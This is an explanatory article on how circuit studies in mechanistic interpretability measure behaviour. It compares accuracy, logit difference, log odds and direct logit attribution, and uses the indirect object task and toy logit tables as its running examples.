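# Continuous measures of behaviour in circuit analysis of language models

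## What a circuit study measures

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers use it to find the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. They mostly do this by changing one internal part, running the network again and checking whether the behaviour weakens. The simplest measure of how much it weakens is the share of prompts that the model still gets right. Most studies instead use a continuous measure, which can change slightly even when the model's answer stays the same. Several such measures are in use, and they can give different results about which parts of a network matter.

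### Logits and the residual stream

A language model takes in a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a possible continuation. These raw scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and only the gaps between them count: adding 1 to every logit leaves the prediction exactly as it was. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total over the vocabulary. For a token i with logit zᵢ, the probability is

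pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. If one token's logit rises by 1 and the others don't change, the ratio of its probability to any other token's grows by a factor of e, about 2.718. How much its probability rises depends on the other tokens' logits, because the total must stay at 1.

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and most of the early circuit studies used, has 12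 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

What makes this design convenient to study is that every component adds its output to the stream and overwrites nothing. At any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, the stream is simply the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The model gets its logits by multiplying the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplication of this kind distributes over a sum, so the logit for "Mary" is a sum too:

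logit(Mary) = u·x₀ + u·c₁ + u·c₂ + … + u·cₙ

Here u is the vector for "Mary" in the unembedding matrix, x₀ is the initial encoding at the last position, and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs that the components added there.

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the unembedding. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the omission as harmless for a fixed input, since the rescaling then mostly multiplies the components' contributions by a common factor. The formula is less exact once an experimenter changes the stream, because the factor changes as well. The sum also counts only what each component adds to the logit directly. An early head may matter a great deal because a later head uses its output, but the early head's own term does not include that effect. Researchers have to intervene on the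 running model to detect such indirect effects.

Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output. A circuit is a subset of the components, or of the edges, said to produce a given behaviour. The size of the graph depends on the units chosen. The recent models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components if the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single MLP neurons.

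*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. Applying this definition requires choosing a measure of performance, and the same set of components might qualify as a circuit under one measure but not another.

### The indirect object task

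*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test case. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The right next token is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule is enough to find it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the last position in the sentence, where it steers a third group, the name mover heads, away from the repeated name, so they copy the other name to the output. Two heads instead lower the logit of the correct name. A component that lowers the model's score on the task in this way is called a negative component. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running in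 their experiments, so the circuit is a claim about attention heads only. In early trials, however, the model could no longer do the task when the researchers disabled every MLP block after the first layer.

The task has stayed in use partly for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists several: the answer is a single token, the names and objects vary in a controlled way, and published results are available for comparison. Barez and colleagues note why the single token matters: most methods for finding circuits still trace the computation behind one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to handle. The task is also one of four in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing such methods.

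Even a task this simple has no single obvious score. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Mueller and colleagues used a different set of sentences and scored models on answers drawn from the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 small was right 92% of the time, and the much larger Llama-3.1 8B only 71%.

Circuit studies pair each such sentence, the clean prompt, with a corrupted prompt, a near copy in which the right answer is different or absent. For the drink sentence, the usual corruption swaps the names' roles by changing one word, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and makes the answer "John". Because everything else is the same, an experiment on this pair can only find components that respond to the change. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* points out that the swap cannot show how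 the model recognises that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name.

Other corruptions reveal other components. One replaces all the names with three unrelated ones, so no name occurs twice and there is no single plausible answer. In their main experiments on GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda (2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*) changed the second mention of the subject and missed most of the three name mover heads. When they corrupted the first two names in the sentence instead, almost every variant of their method found all three.

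### Patching and ablation

An activation is the output that a component produces on a particular prompt. Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from a run on another prompt. In the form that Zhang and Nanda describe, it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the experimenter stores the activations of all components.
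2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation of one component with the stored clean one. All later components then compute as usual from the altered stream.

If the patched run restores the answer "Mary", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experimenter then repeats this run for every other component of interest. Nanda patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of the subject restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position without appearing at any token in between. The experiment shows where the information travels, but not what the model does with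 it there.

Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, the reverse procedure, puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test which are necessary for the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two small examples to show why the procedures are not symmetric.

If the answer requires the right signal from both of two heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only one achieves nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If either head is enough by itself, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one has no effect because the other still supplies the signal. An experimenter who only noised heads one at a time would then conclude that neither matters.

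Something close to the second case happened in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the model's score fell by only 5%, because other heads that are normally inactive on this task began to copy the name.

It is also easy to read too much into successful denoising. In the clean run, a late component receives the results of earlier layers, so patching in its stored activation alone can restore the answer even if most of the computation happened earlier.

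Ablation removes a component's information altogether. The crudest way is to set the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, and suspected that this was because later components rely on the average level of what arrives, for which zero is an arbitrary substitute. They instead used the component's average activation over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps what all such sentences share and discards the identity of the names. A third option is to insert the component's activation from another prompt, which makes ablation and noising the same operation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) adopts the argument for this option that zeros and averages can push the model into states that no real text would produce. The choice does not always change the result, since Li and Subramani reached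 the same conclusions with zeros and with averages.

### Where the measure enters

Each of these procedures requires researchers to choose how to compare two sets of logits. Conmy and colleagues put this choice at the start of the workflow they distilled from earlier studies, where researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric. They then use the metric at three points.

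Researchers first use a measure of behaviour when they score a model's components. Barez and colleagues write the score of a component as M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is any function that turns the model's output into a single number. For the indirect object task, M is most often the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Researchers have used other measures for other tasks. The prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" has many acceptable endings, from 18 to 99, so the original study compared the total probability of the acceptable years with that of the unacceptable ones.

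Researchers also use the measure to decide which components or edges to keep. ACDC, an algorithm introduced by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time. If removing an edge worsens the measure by less than a fixed threshold, the edge stays out. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The threshold is in the same units as the measure, so a threshold of 0.1 in logits is not equivalent to one of 0.1 in probability.

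Li and Subramani keep a set percentage of the highest-scoring components rather than using a fixed cut-off. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living and non-living things, takes the smallest circuit that recovers 85% of the model's score. In *MechRL* (2026), the edges are removed by a program trained by reinforcement learning, with the measure as its reward.

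Finally, the researcher tests the finished circuit, usually by ablating everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. This comparison also uses M. Li and Subramani also ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact and count how many correct answers the model loses.

A study can use different measures at different steps. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* relies mainly on the average logit difference, from ranking the edges to reporting the result, whereas Li and Subramani select the circuit by attribution scores and evaluate it by accuracy. Using a single measure keeps the steps consistent, but it can also hide omissions. If the measure doesn't capture what a component does, that component scores near zero and is dropped during selection, and evaluating the remaining circuit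 with the same measure won't show that anything is missing.

### A toy example

Suppose a model can continue the drink sentence with only "Mary", "John" or one other token. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, but three are enough to compare measures by hand. The clean run uses the prompt in which John gives the drink, and the corrupted run uses the prompt in which Mary gives it. A, B and C are components of the model. Each of the last three rows comes from a separate denoising experiment, which runs the model on the corrupted prompt with the clean activation of one component patched in.

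| Run | Mary | John | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Corrupted, A patched | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Corrupted, B patched | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted, C patched | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The entries are logits. "Mary" counts as the right answer in every row, including the corrupted ones, because denoising tests how much of the clean behaviour comes back. Patches A and B move the logits of the two names in opposite directions by equal amounts. Patch C lowers the logit of "Mary" and leaves that of "John" unchanged, so it represents a negative component. The logit of the third token never changes, which is a simplification, since a patch in a real model usually shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary at least a little.

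## Why counting right answers is not enough

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which a model gives the right answer. A single-token answer counts as right if the correct token has the highest logit, either in the whole vocabulary or among a few chosen candidates. Top-k accuracy counts a prompt as right if the correct token is among the k tokens with the highest logits. Rank is the correct token's position when the vocabulary is sorted from highest logit to lowest. All of these measures depend only on the order of the logits, so they stay the same when the logits change but their order doesn't.

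Here are the toy runs again, scored in each way:

| Run | Top answer | Right? | "Mary" in top 2? | Rank of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mary | yes | yes | 1 |
| Corrupted | John | no | no | 3 |
| Corrupted, A patched | John | no | tie | tied for 2 |
| Corrupted, B patched | Mary | yes | yes | 1 |
| Corrupted, C patched | John | no | no | 3 |

Patch B has only twice the effect of patch A on each name. Measured by accuracy, however, A has no effect and B restores the behaviour completely. Accuracy is the same after patch B as in the clean run, although "Mary" leads "John" by 3 in the clean run and by only 1 after the patch. Rank is a slightly finer measure, since A moves "Mary" from last place to a tie for second.

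Patch C makes "Mary" less likely, but none of the measures changes, because "Mary" was already in last place. An experimenter who relied on them would not discover that C is a negative component. The same can happen in a real model when a patch favours the right answer. When Wang and colleagues patched the two negative heads in GPT-2 small, the right name's lead over the wrong one grew considerably. But accuracy was already 99.3%, so it could rise by at most 0.7 percentage points.

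### Many small contributions

Heimersheim and Nanda give the general argument against discrete measures. Usually many components contribute to the right answer and no single one decides it. A measure with a threshold can then make a substantial contributor look unimportant because its effect is too small to cross the threshold alone. It can also make one contributor look like the only one that matters because it happened to be the one that pushed the model across it.

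Both errors appear if the toy model has two more components, D and E, that each have the same effect as A, and if their effects add. In the corrupted run, "John" leads by 3. Patching either D or E reduces the lead to 1, so in a sweep that patches one component at a time, neither has any effect on accuracy. Patching both puts "Mary" ahead by 1. If the experimenter adds the patches one after the other, the whole change in accuracy comes with the second, whichever component it is. A model whose answer requires signals from two heads at once would give the same result. But D and E don't depend on each other, and the apparent dependence comes entirely from the threshold.

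Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the point with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They plot several measures of one patching experiment against the layer. The rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last two competitors, but doesn't reflect the other changes. For example, the right answer's lead increases again around layer 17, but its rank can't improve any further. Someone who saw only the rank might conclude that the model computes the answer at layer 15, even though the process is gradual. Accuracy can jump in the same way between training checkpoints. It also has no useful gradient, so it can't be used with the faster methods of scoring components, which need one.

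Backup components, like the heads that take over from disabled name movers, make the problem worse. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these components make up for about 70% of what is lost. The remaining 30% is usually still visible on a continuous scale, but it is much less likely than the full effect to change the answer.

### Averaging over many prompts

One reply is that accuracy is computed over many prompts. Over a thousand prompts it can take 1,001 values, so a component with a small effect should change a few answers and one with a large effect should change many.

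The drop in accuracy after ablating a component measures the size of its effect only under certain conditions, because the drop also depends on how many prompts the model was close to getting wrong. Let a prompt's margin be the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so that the model is right when the margin is positive. If ablating a component lowers every margin by d, accuracy falls by the share of prompts whose margin was between 0 and d. When the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 4, ablating a component with d = 1 lowers accuracy by 25 points and ablating one with d = 2 lowers it by 50, so the drop is proportional to d. When they are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the same two ablations lower accuracy by 10 and 20 points. When every margin is above 2, neither ablation changes accuracy.

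Circuit researchers tend to choose tasks that the model performs reliably, and some also discard the prompts it gets wrong, so removing one component changes few answers. When GPT-2 small chooses between two names, it gives the right one a logit 3.56 higher on average. Most of its answers would therefore probably stay right without a component that adds 1 to that difference.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, show how strongly the margin can affect such counts. They tested a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice science questions. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 80.0% of the questions that the model answered correctly, but on only 46.7% of those where the model's margin was as narrow as for its wrong answers. A count of matching answers would thus have made the circuit look much closer to the model on an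 easy set of questions than on a hard one.

Accuracy is also subject to sampling error. With n independent prompts and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 90% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is still almost 1 point. Comparing two circuits on the same prompts is more precise, because only the prompts on which they differ add noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, recommends a continuous score to reduce variance. In one of its examples, using next-token probabilities instead of grading one sampled answer per question reduces the variance by two thirds. Circuit studies wouldn't gain as much, since they normally take the highest-scoring token rather than sampling.

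### Exploring and confirming

Accuracy is still a useful measure for some purposes. Researchers often want to explain whether the model gets the question right, and Heimersheim and Nanda accept this. They distinguish between exploratory and confirmatory patching. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time to find out which ones take part, and they need a measure that gives partial credit. In confirmatory work, they already have a proposed circuit, and they patch many components at once to check whether the model still performs the task. The answer is close to a yes or no, so a discrete measure can suit this work well.

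Wang and colleagues used a top-k measure to test whether the name mover heads copy names. They computed what each head would write to the output if it attended only to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. A finer measure would have added little to such a wide gap.

Recent practice follows roughly the same division. In its experiments, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, uses the logit difference by default to find circuits, then measures accuracy on downstream tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* also reports accuracy but relies on the logit difference, citing an earlier finding by Hanna and colleagues that accuracy alone cannot identify a good circuit.

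Heimersheim and Nanda also expect the choice of measure to matter less at the confirmatory stage, where all measures should agree. Results from Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, suggest that this is too optimistic when the candidate circuits are close. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks. On three tasks, they counted how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 test prompts, and on the task with years, how often it gave an acceptable year. They then scored the same circuits with three continuous measures: the logit difference, the probability difference, and KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each measure gave the better score to the circuit with the lower count in 16% to 18% of pairs.

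Geng and colleagues regard these cases as failures of the continuous measures, but most of the gaps were small. When KL divergence picked the worse circuit, that circuit trailed by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 points, or one to two prompts in a hundred, depending on the method that found it. Some of the disagreement may therefore be measurement noise. Some may also come from the threshold, since, as Geng and colleagues note, a small change near the boundary can flip an answer when a larger change elsewhere does not. Neither explanation is likely to cover every case, because a minority of the gaps were 5 points or more.

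The model's mistakes give a stronger reason to look at individual answers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues scores 0.956 on average logit difference, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model. The circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those that the model gets wrong. On the rest of those, the circuit picks the right name, which makes it better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. Ordinary accuracy would count these mismatches as correct answers. Researchers can see the fault only if they measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

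### Different circuits with the same accuracy

If finished circuits are tested only for accuracy, many different circuits may pass. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such circuits with a method that learns which edges of GPT-2 small to keep. The training objective rewards performing the task with few edges. After finding one circuit, they added a penalty for reusing its edges and ran the search again. To test a circuit, they set all other edges to zero and counted a prompt as right if "Mary" had a higher probability than "John". They used only prompts that the full model gets right by this measure.

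Two of the circuits reached 100% accuracy with mostly different edges. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, out of roughly 32,500, and they share 96, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random selections of the same sizes would share only about 46. The overlap is higher, at 64.2%, when measured by attention heads and MLP blocks instead of edges.

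Further searches found circuits that shared few edges. Across 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits had an average accuracy of 99.59% and together used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. Pairs of circuits for a Python task and several grammatical tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has no single circuit for a task. They support this with a theorem that relies heavily on accuracy. If the right answer's logit exceeds every other by at least γ, and a circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2, the right answer stays on top. In the clean toy run, "Mary" leads the third token by 2, so any circuit that changes each logit by less than 1 still ranks "Mary" first. One circuit could give "Mary" a lead of 0.2 and another a lead of 3.8, and both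 would count as equally faithful when measured by accuracy.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument. It sorts circuits into boxes according to their approximate effect on the logits. If there are more possible circuits than boxes, two of them must share a box. A stricter standard of similarity means smaller boxes and more of them, and their number grows exponentially with the number of logits compared. The argument therefore guarantees much less if the circuits have to match closely over the whole vocabulary.

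A continuous measure would probably expose the weakness of the most extreme of these circuits. The circuit has only three edges, running from the input through the first MLP block to head 10.7 and then to the output, yet it gets 86.7% of prompts right. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative heads that Wang and colleagues identified, but the wiring suggests how the circuit can still succeed. The head receives none of the signals that normally direct its attention, so it presumably attends to all positions equally and lowers the logit of every name in the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" would fall further. The circuit would then rank "Mary" above "John" without making "Mary" a likely next word, whereas the full model gives the right name an average probability of 49%.

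The answer is less clear for the larger circuits. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, with two objectives. When the objective was to match the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, measured by KL divergence, the least similar pair of circuits for the indirect object task overlapped by 34%. With a loss that concerned only the task, the minimum was 6.4%. The circuits trained on KL divergence were larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320, but random selections of that size would overlap by less than 1%, so size doesn't explain the difference. Both objectives are continuous, so continuity doesn't explain it either. KL divergence seems to have made the circuits more alike because it covers the whole output.

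Even so, with an overlap of 34%, most of the edges differ. Makou and colleagues had a similar result when they used a KL threshold to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models. Circuits from the same model differed in structure, but edges found with one set of words also worked with others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, calls the underlying problem overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If two circuits produce identical outputs, no measure of the output can distinguish them, however fine its scale. The paper proposes addressing this by intervening on more specific parts of the model.

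## Logit difference

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. In the notation of Zhang and Nanda, with r for the right answer and r′ for the wrong one,

LD(r, r′) = logit(r) − logit(r′)

For the drink sentence, r is "Mary" and r′ is "John". The toy runs then have these scores:

| Run | Mary | John | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 3 |
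| Corrupted | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Corrupted, A patched | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Corrupted, B patched | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted, C patched | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Patch A adds 2 to the corrupted score and patch B adds 4, so B gets twice the credit of A. Patch C subtracts 1, which identifies C as a negative component.

The wrong answer is usually the right answer to the corrupted prompt, so the score is positive on one prompt and negative on the other. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which tests whether circuits stay the same when a prompt is reworded, calls the gap between the two scores the canonical measure of signal strength in studies of this kind. The gap in the toy example is 6. When an answer has several tokens, as some country names do, *Beyond Patching* uses only the first.

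### Log odds

The logit difference is also a difference of log probabilities. Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token, so it drops out when one log probability is subtracted from another:

log p(Mary) − log p(John) = z(Mary) − z(John)

The left side equals log(p(Mary) / p(John)), the log odds of "Mary" against "John". A logit difference of 3 means odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. In the clean toy run, "Mary" has a probability of 84.4% and "John" 4.2%, which is the same ratio. Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms on the right by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

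This identity is useful when a company offers a model only through an online interface and gives out log probabilities but not logits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can help to explain a closed one, relies on being able to compute the score from two log probabilities.

The odds compare the two names only with each other, not with the rest of the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, yet the right name's average probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability must therefore go to words other than the two names. In the toy example, subtracting 10 from the logits of both names in the clean run would leave the logit difference at 3 but lower the probability of "Mary" from 84% to 0.03%. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions,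 reports probabilities alongside logits partly because probabilities show how an answer compares with everything else the model might say.

### Direct logit attribution

The logit difference suits transformers because it splits into contributions from individual components. If normalisation is ignored for the moment, each name's logit is a dot product with the final residual stream x, and so is their difference:

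LD = (u_Mary − u_John) · x

Like a single logit, the logit difference is a sum with one term for the initial encoding and one for each component. Computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. It takes only one run of the model, with no patching.

Suppose the toy model's residual stream consists of three numbers. The first counts towards both names, the second counts towards "Mary" and against "John", and the third counts towards the other token. The unembedding vectors are then (1, 1, 0) for "Mary", (1, −1, 0) for "John" and (0, 0, 1) for the third token. The clean logits of 5, 2 and 3 could arise as follows:

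| Source | Output | To "Mary" | To "John" | Mary − John | Mary − other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial encoding | (0.5, 0, 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Name-boosting head | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Name mover head | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Negative head | (−1, −0.5, 0) | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Sum | (3.5, 1.5, 3) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The difference between the vectors for "Mary" and "John" is (0, 2, 0), so each source contributes twice its second number to the logit difference. The name mover head contributes 4 and the negative head contributes −1, for a total of 3.

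Heimersheim and Nanda regard the logit difference as a natural unit for transformers because a component can easily add 1 to it, whatever the other components do. A component can't easily multiply the logit difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points, because it would have to adjust its output to what the others had written. For example, a head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name always adds 1 to the logit difference, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting logits. They accept some exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the logit difference already in the residual stream.

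*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits the logit difference by input token instead of by component to find which words in the prompt favoured one answer over the other.

Direct logit attribution can mislead when one component erases another's output. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components clear space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found heads that consistently do this in a four-layer transformer. If an early head in the toy model wrote (0, 2, 0) and a later head wrote (0, −2, 0), the method would assign them 4 and −4. A researcher might then report one strongly positive and one strongly negative component, although their outputs cancel and removing both heads would leave the final logits unchanged.

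### Where normalisation breaks the sum

The sum above leaves out the final normalisation. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common alternative, skips the subtraction. The division is the difficult step because the divisor depends on every component in the stream.

For a single finished run, researchers can record the divisor and divide every term by it, and the terms still add up. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how later layers compensate for ablated ones, did this. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) and *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) show that researchers still do.

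The terms are less reliable for predicting what would happen without a component. Suppose the toy model divides the final stream by its length, then multiplies it by a constant that keeps the clean logits at 5, 2 and 3. Removing the name-boosting head's output shortens the stream from 4.85 to 3.39, so the model scales up what is left. The logit difference rises from 3 to 4.3, although the head's attributed contribution is 0. According to the table, removing the negative head's output should raise the difference to 4, but the removal also lengthens the stream, so the difference rises only to 3.4.

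A component can also get credit for a logit difference it doesn't affect. One that wrote (0.7, 0.3, 0.6), exactly a fifth of the final stream, would get credit for 0.6 of the logit difference. But removing it would shorten the stream without changing its direction, and the normalisation would restore the length. *READ* (2026) raises this objection in work on a video model, where 32–44% of the readout direction lies along the stream and so can't affect the normalised logit. Correcting for this only at the end of the run isn't enough, because a typical block shifts the stream by 23.8% of its length. *READ* therefore averages the correction over the path from the stream before each block to the stream after it.

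*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in GPT-2 small. The researchers computed each attention head's attribution with a fixed divisor. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again and recorded the actual change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two numbers differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual change. The discrepancy disappeared when they replaced the divisors with constants and fine-tuned the model to work without them. A control model that was fine-tuned but kept its normalisation had a discrepancy of 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not help.

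That 49% applies to single logits on ordinary text. The error for a logit difference may be larger or smaller, because rescaling the stream also rescales whatever all the logits have in common, which a difference removes. Some evidence suggests that the broad pattern of results survives. Wang and colleagues left their dot products unscaled after finding that approximations to the final normalisation were complicated and gave similar plots. *Shared relations, specific choices* reports that the signs of its main effects in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 stayed the same when the final divisor was frozen.

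Some neurons, however, act mainly through the divisor. The last MLP block of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. They contribute almost nothing directly to any logit difference, but they can shrink or stretch all logit differences at once by lengthening or shortening the residual stream. Direct logit attribution with a fixed divisor would therefore miss them almost entirely. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their average values, prediction error changed in the original model but not in the version without normalisation.

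### The choice of contrast token

Explaining a logit difference means explaining why the model favours one answer over another, so the explanation depends on the choice of second answer. Philosophers and social scientists call such explanations contrastive, because they explain why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another (the foil). *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good explanation if the alternative was to drink nothing but a poor one if the alternative was tea. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applied the idea to language models by looking for the input words that made a model predict a target token instead of a foil.

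The last two columns of the attribution table show how much the attribution depends on the foil. With "John" as the foil, the name-boosting head contributes nothing, because it raises both names equally. With the third token as the foil, it contributes 3, as much as the name mover head. Both results are correct, because the first contrast measures only which of the two names the model favours, while the second also measures whether it favours a name at all.

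Nanda lists computations that GPT-2 small probably performs on the indirect object task besides picking the right name: recognising English text, predicting that a name should come next, and favouring names already mentioned over new ones. These computations should help "Mary" and "John" about equally, so taking the difference between the two names' logits removes most of their effect. To study how the model predicts that a name should come next, a researcher would need a different foil, such as an ordinary noun, and a corrupted prompt that doesn't call for a name.

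Even between two names, the logit difference can be biased. Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small's final normalisation favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, compared with a total logit difference of about 3. This presumably reflects how often the names occur, since 1 logit multiplies the odds by 2.7 and Nanda says "John" is two to three times as common. The bias cancels on average if each prompt also appears with the names swapped, because it then favours the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other.

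Many tasks have no single natural foil. Nanda suggests using a "basket" of similar tokens for these, for example comparing the logit of "Paris" with the average logit of other European capitals. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does something similar for multiple-choice questions with four options. It subtracts the change in the mean logit of all four options from the change in the right option's logit, so a component also scores higher if it lowers the logits of the wrong options. Because the mean includes the right option, the score is three quarters of the change relative to the mean of the three wrong options, but the ranking of components is the same.

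The margin instead uses whichever wrong answer has the highest logit as the foil. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* uses the margin over a set of candidate answers to determine whether a model or circuit is right. The margin is less convenient for scoring components because the foil can change during the experiment. Suppose a series of patches to the corrupted toy run raises the logit of "Mary" and lowers that of "John" by 1 at each step. At first, each step adds 2 to the margin. Once "John" falls below the third token's logit of 3, that token becomes the foil and each step adds only 1, while the logit difference between the names keeps growing by 2.

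*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which studies models that send each token through only some of their parts, avoids this kink by fixing both tokens in advance. The right answer comes from the dataset, and the foil is the strongest other candidate in the unmodified run. Because the right answer doesn't depend on the model's output, the score also works on questions the model gets wrong, and researchers can keep them.

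### When the wrong answer falls

A logit difference can increase because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce false positives in denoising experiments, where the corrupted run starts with high confidence in the wrong answer. Almost any damage to the model will reduce that confidence.

A patch that damaged the toy model so badly that all three logits became 0 would move the logit difference from −3 to 0, halfway to the clean score of 3. Patch A, which carries information about the right name, moves it only to −1. A ranking by logit difference would therefore place the destructive patch above A, even though it leaves the model unable to tell the names apart. Nanda notes that the same thing happens in the real task, where setting the logits to zero restores 50% of the logit difference if the prompts are symmetric.

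The remedy is to look at each answer's log probability separately. In the corrupted toy run, the log probabilities are −3.2 for "Mary" and −0.2 for "John". An even spread over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would lower both to −10.8, a clear sign of damage. The toy example's three-token vocabulary is too small to show this, because an even spread there would raise the probability of "Mary" to one in three.

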